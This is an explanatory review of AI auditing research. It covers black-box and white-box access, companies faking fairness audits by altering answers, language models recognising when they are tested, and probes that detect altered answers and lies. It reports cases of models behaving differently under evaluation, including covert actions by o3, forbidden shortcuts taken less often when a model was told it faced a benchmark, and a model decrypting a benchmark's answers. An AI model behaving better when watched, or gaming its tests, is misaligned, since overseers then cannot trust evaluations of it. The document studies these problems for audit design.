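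Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is often insufficient. The two papers disagree more about the value of an audit that has only black-box access. Cen and Alur want a standard test that auditors can apply widely and cheaply, and they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues fear that poor audits will create false confidence and then become the norm. They note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

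Cen and Alur's position suits a narrow question with a measurable answer, such as whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates. It is harder to defend when the question is whether a general-purpose model could do something dangerous, because nobody can list all the inputs that matter.

### When a company changes the answers

A black-box test is informative only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains that a company might cheat because making a model fairer can reduce its performance, and the company only has to appear fair to pass an audit. It could recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently from other users' queries. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) also considers a company that works through a dishonest auditor.

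A company can hide a small disparity by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of an audit with 400 queries, 200 from each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's selection rate by 0.005, so a company could reduce the measured gap by 0.01 by changing two answers. If one group had only 20 people, changing one answer would move its rate by 0.05.

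Changing two answers would hide a gap of only 0.01. If the tool selects around half of each group, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard error of about 0.05 in an audit of that size, so even an honest audit could not reliably detect a gap that small. To hide a more serious gap of 0.10, the company would have to change 20 answers.

One defence is to include some check queries whose correct answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from putting them to the public version of the product. Suppose the auditor includes *k* check queries in an audit of *n* queries, and the company changes *m* answers without knowing which ones are checks. If the auditor notices every changed check answer, then

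chance of catching the company ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

If 20 of an auditor's 400 queries were check queries, the auditor would catch a company that changed two answers about 10% of the time, and one that changed 20 answers about 64% of the time. The checks work better against large deceptions, which also matter more. They fail if the company can recognise the check queries or also alters the public product.

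Data access has a similar problem, because a company can hand over a biased selection of its records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how to change a distribution of results so that it looks fair, and whether statistical tests would detect it. It describes the field as an arms race between companies faking compliance and auditors trying to catch them. Comparing the records with an outside source helps, but most auditors of private companies don't have one.

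### When a model recognises the test

A simple scoring tool gives the same answer to the same application unless somebody interferes. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently even if the company is honest.

Many recent models have evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise evaluations, and provides a way to measure how easily models can spot a particular test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where Claude Opus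 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have also tried to measure directly how this recognition affects what models do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and counted how often it then took covert actions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher added one line to a task, telling two Claude models that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

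| Model | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed reasoning about being tested | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Inserted reasoning about being tested | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told it was a benchmark | Taking a forbidden shortcut | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told it was a benchmark | Taking a forbidden shortcut | 57% | 53% |

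The o3 result is good evidence of a causal effect because the researchers changed the reasoning in both directions and the behaviour changed to match. The Fable 5.2 result is striking but tentative, because it comes from a few days' work on a single artificial task and peralice warns that the added line was an unusually obvious clue.

Other studies point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.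 A model can therefore look less safe in a test than it is in use because it has misunderstood what the evaluator wants.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the test, so an evaluator cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves, say, ten percentage points better under test.

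Companies do not always publish enough for readers to make the correction themselves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internals on transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator had earlier declined to assess a leading model because it voiced awareness of tests too often for the results to be reliable.

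Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need a model's full written reasoning, its activations and, where a company has developed one, a way to suppress the model's sense of being tested. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from this access, but its argument is good. Nobody could have run the o3 experiment with black-box access, because it required editing the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is also not enough. Anthropic's tools found signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

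Hsu and Arnesen's study also supports access to records. They could compare tests with real use only because OpenAI had evidence of both. Without records of ordinary use, an outsider who can run a model can measure how it behaves in tests, but not how far that differs from its behaviour with customers. For AI agents, this is a strong reason to ask for logs as well as testing access.

### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

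Cen returned to the question of access in November 2026. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different resources and measured how well each one did. Each auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones.

The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained, which they used as a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

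| | Fairness gaps | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Does the reported answer belong to this query or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Queries or transcripts | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 per model | 100 to 3,000 per model |
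| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output, which was either a classifier's yes-or-no prediction or the text of a language model's reply. At the next level, it also received the raw score behind the prediction, or a summary of the probabilities the language model had given the words in its reply. The researchers then revealed the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output) one at a time, starting nearest the output.

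They hoped to find an "exchange rate" between the number of queries a probe gets and how much of the model it sees. If a probe with more queries can match one that sees more of the model, an auditor could ask for more queries when a company refuses access to the internals.

### Fairness gaps: more queries beat a closer look

Goyal and colleagues trained the 1,650 classifiers on artificial data. To produce a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating two groups differently and penalised others for it. They scored each probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps. If two classifiers each have a gap of 0.20 and a probe estimates 0.15 for one and 0.27 for the other, its errors are 0.05 and 0.07, which average 0.06.

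Seeing more of the model reduced this error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Queries matter here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can already see the outputs, and the main difficulty is that a small sample gives an uncertain average. If a model selects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, and the auditor submits *n*₁ and *n*₂ queries, the standard error of the measured gap is

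√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With both rates near one half and 50 queries for each group, this is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10.

| Queries for each group | Standard error of the gap | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 500 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | ±0.02 |

An auditor who measured a gap of 0.10 using 50 queries per group could not rule out that the model treated the groups alike. With 5,000 queries per group, the same gap would be clear evidence of a disparity. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries, but queries to a scoring tool are usually cheap. Limiting them could therefore harm a fairness audit more than withholding the model's internals would. *Auditing AI*, an earlier essay for general readers by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, suggested that such a limit might be appropriate, because someone with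 unlimited answers could in theory rebuild the model.

The finding about computing power is less relevant to real audits. An auditor can calculate a fairness gap by counting and subtracting, without training a neural network. Some of the smallest probes also had layers only one or two units wide, because they had to spread few parameters over a large input, so part of the benefit of a bigger probe came from having wider layers. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 similar models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and no ordinary auditor would have such a collection.

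### Altered answers: a closer look is decisive

In the second task, the simulated developer cheated by running the model on a different input and reporting the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The researchers chose a substitute input that resembled the original but produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish honest answers from altered ones.

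The measure of success was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

A probe given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its number of queries or parameters. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, especially when the probe had access to more of the model. A larger probe rarely helped.

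Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69. That average includes probes with very few queries, and the best probes did better, but full access did not make detection reliable in every case.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose the nearest substitute without matching its confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. A more sophisticated developer could try to fake the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but they did not test it.

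The experiment shows that a yes-or-no answer is almost useless for detecting this kind of cheating when the auditor has nothing to compare it with. The probe's only inputs were the query and the prediction. A real black-box auditor using check queries can also compare the answer with the public product's, or with a known correct answer, so the score of 0.50 doesn't mean that such an auditor is helpless.

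### Lies: good detection that does not carry over

The third task used real language models. In transcripts from the existing Liars' Bench collection, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

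| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All six hidden layers tested | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer made a large difference, and access to the others added little. On average, a probe given one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given no layers and 3,000 transcripts, so more transcripts did not fully make up for less access. A probe with 25 times as many parameters gained at most 0.035.

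The results differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with access to one layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without layer access scored 0.88. The two scores were nearly equal for Gemma, and for Mistral the larger set of transcripts scored higher, at 0.88 to 0.85. A regulator that studied only one model might therefore choose between requiring access to the internals and accepting more transcripts based on a result that doesn't hold for other models.

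Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 can produce many false positives when lies are rare. It might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 replies the probe would flag 95 lies and almost 5,000 honest replies.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it deliberately gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the third, it described itself as the opposite of what it normally claimed to be. With the most transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

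The next table shows how much access helped with each new kind of lie, using 3,000 transcripts and averaging over probe sizes. Each pair gives the AUROC with the reply text alone, then with all the hidden layers. A dash means the collection had no suitable transcripts for that model.

| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.63, 0.87 | – |
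| Choosing a wrong option | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.74 | – |
| False self-description | 0.73, 0.81 | – | – | 0.65, 0.79 |

Full access still beat the text alone in every case, though sometimes only barely, but more access was not always better. For wrong options, the Llama and Mistral probes did best with word probabilities (0.57 and 0.56) and were no better than guessing when they also used the hidden layers. More transcripts also made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

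The probes probably learned partly to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which were absent when a model lied for another reason. The drop for Llama was smallest on false self-descriptions, where some of the hidden instructions also told the model to lie. An auditor looking for unprompted deception should therefore put little trust in a detector trained only on lies that researchers ordered, however well it scores on them.

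### What "data" meant in the experiment

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together, according to an audit's purpose. The results support this, but they do not settle whether data access matters more than testing access, because the study uses "data" in a different sense. It means the number of queries an auditor makes in the first two tasks and the number of labelled transcripts in the third. No probe received a model's training data, a company's logs or a record of what later happened to anyone. The first task compared many tests with few, and access to a model's internals with access to its outputs, but both comparisons concern testing access.

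The choice of fairness measure also favoured testing access, because an auditor can measure a gap in average predictions from outputs alone. To compare error rates, the auditor would also need outcome data.

Two earlier experiments are more relevant to the wider dispute. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' game had both the training data and the weights, so the results could not establish which mattered more. Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested training data and queries separately and found the data alone far more useful than queries alone, though an auditor with both and an adaptable safety test did better still. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their method to training data, documents and logs. A direct comparison would also have to include outcome data and flaws that nobody planted.
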